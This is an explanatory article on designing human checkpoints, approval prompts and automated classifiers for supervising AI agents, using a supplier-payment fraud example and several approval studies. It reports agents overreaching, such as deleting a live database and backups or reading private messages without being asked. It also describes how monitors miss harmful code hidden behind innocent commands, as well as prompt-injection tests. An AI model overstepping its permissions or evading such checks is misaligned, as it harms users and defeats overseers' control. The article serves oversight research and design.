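# Human checkpoints and required reasoning in the design of AI agent interfaces

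## Supervised agents and the purpose of a checkpoint

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as files, browsers, email or payment systems. People who use agents supervise them by approving a plan, allowing or refusing particular actions, or looking over the result. A checkpoint is a point, fixed in advance, where the agent cannot continue until a person has made a decision. That person is called the reviewer and may be the agent's user or someone appointed to the job.

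A checkpoint only guarantees that someone responded to it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the EU's AI Act and many company guidelines rely on human oversight as a safeguard, but they argue that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable. Its reliability depends largely on where the agent stops, what the reviewer sees at that point, and whether the reviewer can restart the work just by answering "yes".

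### What an agent does and where a person can come in

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), published by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use instead of following a fixed script. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, and adjusts, repeating this loop until it finishes or needs human input. In Anthropic's example, an agent files receipts from a business trip by transcribing each photo, picking out the amount and vendor, and submitting the expense. If the company's system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly limit and the agent does not know the limit, it may ask whether it should fetch the expense policy.

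The model in an AI agent acts by emitting a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies details such as a payee, an amount and an account number. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, other software then runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which continues from there. Because nothing happens until that software runs the request, a designer can have a person check it first. For some tools, including web search, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers, and the customer's application normally sees the call only after the operation has finished. A company that wants a person to approve those calls beforehand has to run the tool itself.

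The gap matters because an agent's mistakes have effects outside the conversation. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) observes that an error that would only have been text in a chat can become a deleted file or an unintended transfer. An action's size is a poor guide to its danger, since a single click can confirm a destructive operation.

A person can intervene at four points in an agent's work. Before the agent carries out its plan, the person can set limits and correct the proposed steps. During the work, the person can interrupt, or the agent can stop to ask. Anthropic reports that users interrupt Claude only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, while Claude checks in roughly twice as often. Stops that the agent initiates depend on it noticing that it is unsure, so they do not protect against mistakes it makes confidently. A stop before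 a consequential action, such as a payment, can avoid this weakness because the action triggers it regardless of the agent's confidence. Review at the end lets the person see the whole result, but it comes too late to prevent irreversible actions.

### An example: the changed bank details

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. Every week the agent reads the invoices in a shared mailbox, checks the quantities and prices on each against its purchase order, and prepares a payment run, the batch of transfers that goes to the bank. This week there are forty invoices, and thirty-nine are routine. The fortieth comes from a packaging supplier the company has used for years. The invoice matches its purchase order to the cent, but the bank account on it is new. An email explains that the supplier has changed banks. The agent updates the supplier's record and adds the payment to the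 run.

Software of this kind is already on sale. Microsoft's Payables Agent takes PDF invoices from a mailbox and drafts purchase invoices, and Microsoft lists creating a new vendor among the high-risk actions that require human approval. Dynamics Communities' *Purchase Order Matching with the Business Central Payables Agent*, a page from a user group, describes an update that lets the agent also match invoices to purchase orders.

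The new account may be genuine, or it may be part of a common fraud in which a criminal changes a known supplier's payment details. U.S. Bank calls this the payment instruction switch. It is a form of business email compromise, which the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) estimates caused $3 billion in losses in 2025. Victims may not recover their money. An IC3 leaflet on recalling stolen transfers reports 3,574 incidents in 2025 with losses of $833 million, of which $507 million was frozen. The leaflet advises never changing payment details without verifying the change with the intended recipient.

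The reviewer cannot rule out fraud from the agent's material alone, because a fraudster could have written both the invoice and the email. The reviewer has to check elsewhere, for instance by calling the supplier on a number the company already had. A second approver adds little protection if they skip the same check. In another of U.S. Bank's scenarios, two people approve a wire transfer that the chief executive never requested.

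Forms of supervision differ in how they would handle the fortieth invoice. A **permission prompt** is a request to allow or refuse a single tool call, such as opening a file or editing a supplier's record. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that applications show such prompts and that a person always be able to deny a call. But people who see many prompts approve most of them, and here the prompt that matters arrives among dozens of others and looks like a routine address correction.

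With **plan approval**, the reviewer accepts, edits or rejects the agent's proposed steps before the agent carries them out. The plan in this case is to read the invoices, match them, update supplier records where necessary and prepare the run. The reviewer approves this sensible plan before anyone has opened the fortieth invoice, so the approval cannot be a judgement about the new account. However, a reviewer who foresees the problem can require a further decision before any money goes to a changed account.

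That condition creates a second checkpoint, triggered by the danger. The payment software holds any transfer to an account that has changed since the last payment until a named person approves or rejects it. A permission prompt can do the same job if nobody can switch it off, but many products let users choose "always allow". The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises companies to build the controls on higher-risk actions into the surrounding system rather than rely on written instructions to the agent. It also suggests refusing an action by default when the human supervisor is unreachable.

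A **required reasoning input** is something the person must state or write, beyond yes or no, before the agent continues. It can accompany any checkpoint. At the payment stop, the form might ask whom the reviewer spoke to at the supplier and where the telephone number came from. A reviewer who has not called cannot answer truthfully. A box labelled "reason for approval" is much weaker, because the reviewer can write "supplier has changed banks", which comes straight from the suspicious email. IMDA suggests approval or rejection for simple actions, editing for plans, and a written justification for high-risk actions. The framework collects current practice, so this is a recommendation and not a finding that justifications improve decisions.

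### Why a person who is present may not judge

Suppose the checkpoint works, and the reviewer is looking at the fortieth payment, which the agent has labelled "matched, ready to pay". Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, makes the reviewer more likely to approve it. IMDA, as quoted by Computer Weekly, describes the bias as over-trusting a system that has performed reliably in the past. This makes good agents hard to supervise, because after months of correct matches the reviewer reasonably expects another and is right thirty-nine times out of forty. Accepting a wrong output is called overreliance, and rejecting a right one is called underreliance.

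Mitchell and colleagues describe anchoring as a greater readiness to agree with an AI system's decision when people see it before they have formed their own. A reviewer who sees the supplier's file and the invoice before the result "matched" can compare the two account numbers themselves instead of checking a conclusion they have already been given.

The reviewer may also have lost track of what the agent has been doing. Human-factors researchers call the missing knowledge situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding the relevant state of things. The reviewer of a finished run has only the summary, whereas someone processing the invoices by hand would have read the supplier's email when it arrived and might have noticed an odd sender address.

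*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation produces this position, drawing on process plants and aircraft. Bainbridge pointed out that designers who think operators are unreliable automate what they can and leave operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator then mostly monitors. Manual skill deteriorates without use, and knowledge of the process becomes harder to recall. The operator also loses the running picture of the plant that manual operators built up, sometimes by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before taking over. Yet when an operator has to take over from the automation, something has usually gone wrong, and handling it requires more skill than normal operation does.

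Later writers reduce Bainbridge's argument to a single irony, that the more an automated system can do, the less prepared a person is to step in when it fails. "Ironies of Automation" describes several, and another is just as relevant to checkpoints. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can follow at the speed it works, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

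Bainbridge also cited laboratory studies of vigilance, which indicated that even highly motivated people cannot monitor effectively for more than about half an hour when little is happening. This favours checkpoints, since an agent that stops does not need constant watching. The parallel with her operators is also imperfect because some of them had only seconds or minutes to deal with a process that kept running, whereas a payment run can usually wait while someone rings a supplier. A checkpoint can therefore give the reviewer time, but it cannot supply knowledge that the reviewer no longer has.

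Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents and conclude that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Their position paper draws on earlier research and does not test reviewers over time. They consider the objection that people will adapt, just as people learned to judge search results, and reply that a search engine returns something to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. This is a good argument that overseeing an agent is harder, but whether people can learn to do it and how quickly unused skills fade are separate empirical questions.

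### Cognitive forcing functions

One response to these tendencies comes from medicine. *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003) attributed most diagnostic errors in emergency departments to faulty thinking, and proposed that doctors learn to interrupt it by monitoring their own reasoning, which is called metacognition. A forcing strategy in this sense is a rule doctors apply to themselves, such as naming the alternatives before settling on a diagnosis.

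Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 2*, classed such rules as forcing functions, which vary in strength. Some, such as removing concentrated potassium solutions from hospital wards, make a particular mistake impossible. Others are explicit if-then rules, and some merely encourage the better response.

In interface design, a cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes a person think analytically before they can accept a suggestion. Mitchell and colleagues' examples include having users record their own view before they see the agent's, and asking questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" The doctor had to remember the rule, whereas software can impose it every time. This helps if, as Croskerry and colleagues maintain, people are mostly unaware of their biases while being influenced by them. But software can only impose the question, and the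 medical evidence gives modest grounds for confidence that users will think analytically in response. Croskerry and colleagues cite a test in which cognitive forcing strategies had minor effects. They also mention emergency physicians who assess the patient before reading the nurse's notes, which is similar to asking reviewers for their view first, and say that there are no published examples of this practice.

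### Four meanings of preserving human judgement

Taking potassium off the ward prevents an error without relying on anyone's judgement. A company could likewise set its payment software to block every change of account, which would stop the fraud but also block genuine changes of bank. Preserving human judgement is a different aim, and the phrase can mean at least four things.

| Meaning | In the invoice example | What would count as evidence |
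|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | The reviewer stops the payment to a fraudster's account | The catch rate, meaning the share of wrong or dangerous proposals that reviewers stop, read alongside the share of sound ones they reject |
| Forming a view independently | The reviewer assesses the new account before seeing "matched, ready to pay" | A judgement on record from before the agent's proposal appeared |
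| Being able to explain the decision | The reviewer can tell an auditor what they checked and why it was enough | Reasons that agree with what the reviewer actually did |
| Keeping the skill | The reviewer could process the invoices, and spot the odd one, without the agent | Performance on unaided work after months of using the agent |

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. A reviewer who rejects every changed account catches every case of this fraud without showing any ability to tell a false change from a real one. A reviewer can form an independent view and still be wrong. Someone who approved the payment in two seconds can write a respectable explanation afterwards from the agent's trace, the record of its steps and stated reasons. Bainbridge found the same problem in control rooms, where managers made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but "people can write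 down numbers without noticing what they are".

Skill is the easiest of the four to overlook, because its loss can stay hidden while performance is good. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. An afternoon's experiment with experienced accounts staff could find an excellent catch rate but would not show whether those skills will be lost over time.

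The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues list divide along similar lines. They propose seeded errors (known mistakes placed among real proposals) to test whether reviewers still catch them, recording a view in advance to counter anchoring, and regular work without AI to maintain expertise. They add that one mechanism can serve several goals. Even so, if recording a view first makes reviewers agree with the agent less often, a separate test is needed to show that they stop more fraudulent payments, and a much longer one to show that they could still do the accounts themselves.

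## What happens when people must approve every action

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asked for the user's approval by default before running a command or changing a file. The known weakness of this design is approval fatigue, where people who see many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. Two experiments from that month measured how many unwanted actions people stop when they must approve every action. Participants stopped fewer than one in seven in one experiment and about three in five in the other.

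### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the larger experiment. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything harmful.

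The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

That fall fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can explain only a small part of the result, because testers who met the dangerous command early still approved it about 83% of the time. Each tester met only one such command, so the fall comes from comparing different people rather than following each person through a session. People who click quickly may have been more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, which would account for some of the fall.

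Auto mode hands most approvals to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether each action may run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the programmer can review them later in the project's version history. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that favours blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. After a block, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to decide.

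### What the human reviewer added

Anthropic also compared auto mode's decisions with the testers' on each command. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
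| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A system that ran a command only when both reviewers approved it would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the software stops alone. Nothing in the table suggests that people notice different dangers from the ones a classifier notices. Testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, but they would have stopped about 16 at their overall rate.

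The catch rate depends heavily on whether the person or auto mode makes the final decision. If the person could overrule auto mode, and approved the commands it flagged as often as the testers approved them without a flag, only the 137 commands that both rejected would stay blocked, and the catch rate would fall to 13%. A warning from the classifier would presumably make people more careful, but Anthropic did not test that arrangement.

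### How people treat prompts in daily use

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, having earlier put the figure at 93%. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If one request in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approved 99.1% of the requests it received.

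Many people avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules covered any program written in a language such as Python, which lets almost anything through. About 62% of active command-line users had at some point either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

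Programmers' own accounts of how they review requests are only slightly more flattering. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed a larger group, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reviewing defeated the purpose of a fast tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Most respondents (76.6%) said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it fails when a dangerous request looks routine.

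Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes the work in terms of the user's goal and arrives before the agent has done anything, so it is easy to change. The 39% rejection rate is good evidence that people read plans and respond to them. It is much weaker evidence that they judge plans well, because nobody has established which plans were bad. A user may reject a sound plan after changing their mind, or because the original request left something out, and the same user may approve a plan with a serious flaw. Someone who rejected 39% of plans at random would match Anthropic's figure while approving about 61% of the flawed ones.

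### How far the Claude Code result can be trusted

The testers worked on an artificial project, so none of their own work was at risk. Programmers working on their own code would care more about the damage and would know better which files a command should touch. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the article that announced the product's new status. The article does not include the experiment's false-alarm rate, the share of harmless commands that each reviewer would have refused. In Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 tool calls by its employees, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions.

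These are reasons to doubt the exact figure of 13.6%, but the error would have to be very large to reverse the comparison. Reviewers who stopped three times as many of the commands as the testers did would have stopped about 41%, less than half the share that auto mode stopped.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. It covered sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, and only from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live company database.

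The comparison measures serious harm as a share of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose that in each mode, 6 of every 10,000 sessions caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual sessions and 250 of the automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Users also chose their mode, and those who chose auto mode may give their agents different work from those who chose manual. Auto mode may be safer, but this comparison alone cannot establish that.

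Auto mode's 89% also applies to commands that were clearly dangerous. Anthropic found that the classifier missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a piece of work does not authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history.

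Independent tests in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used harder cases. The requests were deliberately ambiguous, with a clear aim but unclear limits, and auto mode let through about four in five of the actions that went too far. This was partly because many of these actions were edits to project files, which the classifier never examines. Anthropic had reported a lower rate, but Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of task and do not treat it as a contradiction.

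In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode with other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier, so they tested its design more than the product Anthropic ships. On one benchmark, about 15% of tasks ended in harm with auto mode, compared with about 20% for an agent with no approval step. When an innocent-looking command started a program containing the harmful code, most tasks still ended in harm.

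People also miss attacks hidden behind familiar script names. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, reports on about 409,000 decisions in a developer's browser game, where players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Players missed 52.5% of these attacks, even though the game displayed the script's suspicious contents just above the prompt. They missed 28.4% of other attempts to steal data or run malicious code.

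Auto mode's most impressive result concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Trajectory Labs, a firm commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 such attempts against each of three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks switched off, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) asks for more independent confirmation and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

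### An experiment in which people stopped more

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who do not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other 7 went beyond them, which Yan calls "overreach". The overreach included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading the user's private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

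Yan compared three designs. In the first, 34 people approved or denied every action. In the second, a model reviewed the actions for 44 people, letting some through and referring the rest to them. In the third, 35 people wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

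People who approved every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, compared with 54% in the automated-review group and 40% in the rules group. After statistical adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the per-action approval group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). That difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the 14.5-point gap between the rules and automated-review groups did not. Late in the study, Yan recruited extra people for the rules group only, but the main result held without them.

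Per-action approval also blocked more than automated review (142 of 238 against 166 of 308), but this lead of about 6 percentage points is not reliable. Yan reports no direct test of it. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a 95% interval from about 3 points in favour of automated review to 14 points in favour of per-action approval. That interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats each person's seven decisions as independent.

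A more basic reason not to read this as a victory over automation is that Yan's reviewing model could only allow an action or refer it to the participant, not block it. It referred all 7 overreach actions, and participants approved 46% of them. If the model had been able to block everything it referred, it would have stopped all 7, along with 3 of the 11 necessary actions. The 54% of overreach actions that participants blocked therefore reflects decisions people made after a filter. The filter cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10, of which 7 were overreach, but participants blocked no larger a share of the overreach than people who saw every action.

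The rules failed because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which left them to decide later in the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 by hand, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Private information is the clearest case. Every action of this kind in the simulation was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything legitimate, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never".

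People with rules approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. They may have felt that their rules already protected them, but Yan did not ask why they approved these actions. The groups also saw different actions, because "never" rules removed some before anyone could judge them. Participants reported feeling equally in control under all three designs, so their sense of control did not indicate how much overreach they had stopped.

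### Why the two experiments differ

Some of Anthropic's testers saw more than 50 prompts, while Yan's participants saw at most 18. This difference cannot account for most of the gap in catch rates, because the testers' rate was only about 17% even near the start of a session.

How often dangerous requests appear, and whether people are looking for them, seems to matter more. Players of the browser game knew they were hunting for threats, and scalex.dev estimates that about a third of the commands they saw were dangerous. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The table gives the share of bad requests that people stopped when shown an ordinary prompt or its nearest equivalent.

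| Source | Reviewers | Bad requests among those shown | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers doing a coding task | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers reviewing requests | 50% | 45% |
| Yan | 34 people supervising an assistant | 39% | About 60% |
| scalex.dev | Players warned about threats | About 34% | About 66% |

In the three studies with higher catch rates, reviewing was the whole task and bad requests were common. Anthropic's testers had programming to do, and the prompts interrupted it. Real work is more like the testers' situation, since dangerous commands are rare and people use an agent to get something else done. The higher rates therefore probably overstate how often people catch dangerous commands in everyday use. This is an inference, because the studies differ in many ways and none changed how often dangerous requests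 appeared while keeping everything else the same.

Plain wording may also have helped Yan's participants. Anyone can understand "Post publicly that you're going traveling", whereas a shell command can be opaque even to a programmer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a prompt for permission to run a Python setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Wording cannot be the only factor, though, because the game's players caught two-thirds of the threats while reading ordinary technical commands.

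A user's background could change the result in either direction. Programmers understand commands better, but many have also spent months clicking through them. Yan excluded people who work in software, and no study has tested programmers and non-programmers on the same prompts.

Finally, the two experiments counted different things as failures. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, but some of Yan's overreach was only unrequested. In the group that had to approve every action, 88% allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% allowed the public post. Yan's figures show how firmly people hold an agent to its original instructions, but some of the approvals counted as misses may have come from people who reasonably decided that the new action was a good idea.

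### Fewer prompts or better ones

Developers who want to replace routine prompts argue that these prompts make people less safe. Trębacz and colleagues, who built OpenAI's reviewer, describe users who grow frustrated and switch the restrictions off, write rules that approve far too much, or approve commands they do not understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* provides some evidence of the resulting damage. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 user reports it examined. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of those 105 and uninformative prompts in 31, with some reports involving both.

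An automated reviewer removes most interruptions. In an example based on OpenAI's internal use, 720 of an agent's 10,000 actions would have required manual approval. With the reviewer, the agent stops to ask the user only 3 times. The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and by November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

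Another argument is that unnecessary prompts use up attention that reviewers need for dangerous ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the reviewer had to check every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions to the reviewer reduced that to 42%, even though the software then allowed some dangerous actions without asking. The simulation also shows how an attacker could bury one harmful request under many harmless ones. The fatigue curve is not based on human data, so the result shows what would happen if reviewers tired in this way, not how quickly they actually tire.

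Those who want human review redesigned reply that the experiments tested a bad form of it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents present information in a way that follows their own processing and leaves users to work out what matters. On this view, a catch rate of 13.6% reflects the design of the prompt as much as the reviewer's performance. They call for friction at selected points, displays that help reviewers regain their understanding of the work, and rotation of reviewers before their attention fails. They also warn that if developers train agents on people's responses, careless approval could reinforce behaviour that careful reviewers would have stopped. Salerno and colleagues similarly argue that software setting permission rules should not treat repeated approval as a settled preference, because it may reflect tiredness.

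Hossain and colleagues found some evidence that redesigning the approval prompt helps. Their volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, but 32.5% when the display included the user's original instructions and a full record of the agent's steps. Approval fell to 24.2% when the display also stated the combined effect of those steps, although this further drop could be due to chance. Approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. The reduction in unsafe approvals is large for a change of display, but each group had only 20 people, and they expected half of the requests to be unsafe. Yan's results suggest that wording alone should not be relied on, since participants who read plain descriptions still approved 40% of the overreaching actions.

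Automated checks leave some questions that only a person can answer. Anthropic found its classifier weakest at deciding what the user had agreed to, which the user already knows. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Trębacz and colleagues say their reviewer does not guarantee security and would not protect against a model that deliberately hid its intentions. In the invoice example, a classifier built like auto mode's would receive the instruction to pay suppliers and the tool call that changes an account number. It would not receive the supplier's email and would have no way to check whether anyone had telephoned the supplier.

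The two proposals are more compatible than the argument between their supporters suggests, because good review takes time. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with a conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the most informative display. At 33 seconds each, a hundred prompts would take a reviewer 55 minutes, and five would take less than three. If a company leaves the routine steps to software, its reviewers have time to spend much longer than 33 seconds on a payment to a changed account.

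## Choosing where the agent must stop

Cutting a hundred approval prompts to five helps only if the five cover the actions that matter. A designer can find those actions by listing everything the agent can do and sorting the list by consequence, then decide how closely to supervise each one. This design argument follows from the evidence about approval fatigue, but no experiment directly supports it.

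### Sorting actions by consequence

The list should describe effects rather than tools, because a single "edit" tool may change both a supplier's postal address and its bank account, which are very different acts. Chen and colleagues point out that the form of an action and its authority vary separately. A shell command is often easier to audit than a mouse click, but it usually has more direct power over files and networks. Writing the list also reveals actions the agent never needs, and the company can withdraw its access to those.

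The designer then looks at four properties of each action, starting with whether anyone can reverse it. An action is reversible only if someone will notice the mistake in time and still have the means to undo it. Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, recounts a company founder's report that a coding agent deleted the firm's live database and its backups with a single call to a cloud provider. A designer who was relying on those backups might have wrongly classed the deletion as reversible.

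The size of the harm means the worst plausible outcome of an action, added up over all the times the agent might repeat it. An agent that wrongly pays a $50 charge 400 times has lost $20,000 without making a large payment. Effects on outsiders deserve separate attention because a company cannot recall an email or a transfer on its own, and the recipients had no say in how the company supervises its agent.

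The last property is whether the decision depends on something only the person knows or can find out, such as what a customer agreed to by phone.

These properties point to one of four treatments:

- **Automatic execution** suits actions that are minor, internal and easy to undo.
- **An automated check** suits actions that could do harm when the system already holds the information needed to spot it, such as a total that does not match an order.
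- **Grouped review** means that a person looks at many similar actions in one sitting and can reject any of them individually. It suits actions that need a human eye but can wait, or that someone can still undo afterwards.
- **A checkpoint** suits actions that could do serious harm, if nobody could reverse the harm or the decision depends on the person's own knowledge.

If only the person knows the answer but a wrong guess would do little harm, the agent can guess and list its guess with others for the person to review in a batch. Designers can also combine treatments. For example, an automated check can block a dangerous payment before the reviewer sees it.

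Grouped review is weak if the screen offers only one button for the whole batch, because it is then a permission prompt with more items. The software should therefore separate exceptions from the group before the person sees it, and group items similar enough that an unusual one stands out.

### Sorting the payment run

The supplier-payment agent does few kinds of thing, so its list is short.

| Action | What decides the treatment | Treatment |
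|---|---|---|
| Read invoices in the mailbox | Changes nothing | Automatic execution |
| Match invoices to purchase orders | The system holds both documents | Automated check, with mismatches going to a person |
| Correct a supplier's postal address | Internal and easy to undo | Automatic execution, with a log |
| Change a supplier's telephone number | The company may later use it to verify a payment | Grouped review, keeping the old number |
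| Query a wrong quantity with a supplier | Reaches an outsider, but can wait | Grouped review of drafts |
| Pay 39 matched invoices to unchanged accounts | Hard to recall, but the company has paid these accounts before | Automated check, then grouped review before release |
| Pay one invoice to a changed account | Possibly unrecoverable, and someone must call the supplier | Checkpoint |

Changing a telephone number is riskier than changing a postal address when the company calls that number to verify changes to bank accounts. A fraudster who changes the number first and the bank account later will receive the verification call. Sorting actions by type would miss this difference, because both the number and the address are contact details.

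Editing the bank account record is reversible, and it becomes dangerous only when a payment relies on it. The company could stop the agent at the edit, but a checkpoint at the payment also covers changes made by staff or by another program. A similar proposal for shopping agents in Fortune (2026) would have the retailer check the user's approved rule "where the money moves", and suggests that a bank transfer could trigger a fresh confirmation.

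The reviewer now has a list of thirty-nine payments to look over, one payment to investigate, and occasionally a few drafts or contact details.

### Before, during or after the work

A misunderstanding takes the least effort to correct when the user is reviewing the agent's plan. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan, and in most sessions it cannot edit the user's source files until the user approves the plan. The user can edit the plan in a text editor or send the agent back to planning. Users reject these plans at a high rate, which suggests that they use this step to correct misunderstandings.

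When users approve a plan in Claude Code, they also choose how to supervise the rest of the work. They can usually approve the plan and continue in auto mode, approve it and review each edit by hand, or keep planning. One keypress can therefore both accept the plan and give up later prompts, although these are separate decisions. There is also a small risk of approving a plan by accident, because Shift+Tab normally switches between modes but approves the plan when pressed at the approval prompt.

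Users who confirm steps during the work can consider facts that nobody knew when the plan was written. For example, in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, Constantin (2026) reports that users of ChatGPT Wallet, which lets OpenAI's agents buy things, review the items, the total and the card before each purchase, then approve it with a check such as Face ID. The agent stops immediately before payment, when the user can see the actual amount. Face ID establishes who approved the purchase, but not whether they read the total. OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents buy things without approval for each purchase, within limits on spending, categories or time periods.

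OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, also stop before they affect outsiders. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a dot that noticed its user had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. A dot looking for useful work in the background has only read-only tools. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes Custom Rules, which users write themselves, and a separate check before a dot acts. User-written rules did poorly in Yan's experiment, so the separate check may matter more.

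OpenAI uses the edge of a workspace as the stopping point for agents that work on a computer's files. By default, the agent can read and edit files inside the workspace but asks before using the internet or going outside it. Users can instead send these requests to an automated reviewer or allow full access. This boundary is easy to enforce, but it sorts actions by location, and an irreplaceable document may well be inside the workspace, where the agent can edit it without asking.

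Claude Code's auto mode comes closer to sorting actions by their consequences. By default, its classifier blocks the agent from deploying to live systems, mass-deleting cloud storage and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. A user can lift many of these blocks, but only by naming the specific danger. "You can force-push" is not enough, because it leaves out which branch of the project's history the agent may overwrite. Companies can add rules that require a human decision even in auto mode, but these rules match the text of a command, so a differently written command with the same effect may not trigger them.

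Review at the end suits work that can still be undone. Claude Code's "accept edits" mode lets the agent change project files freely, and the user inspects the changes later. It also allows common file commands, including deletion, inside the project folder. If a deleted file was never saved in version control, the reviewer may find the mistake but be unable to restore the file.

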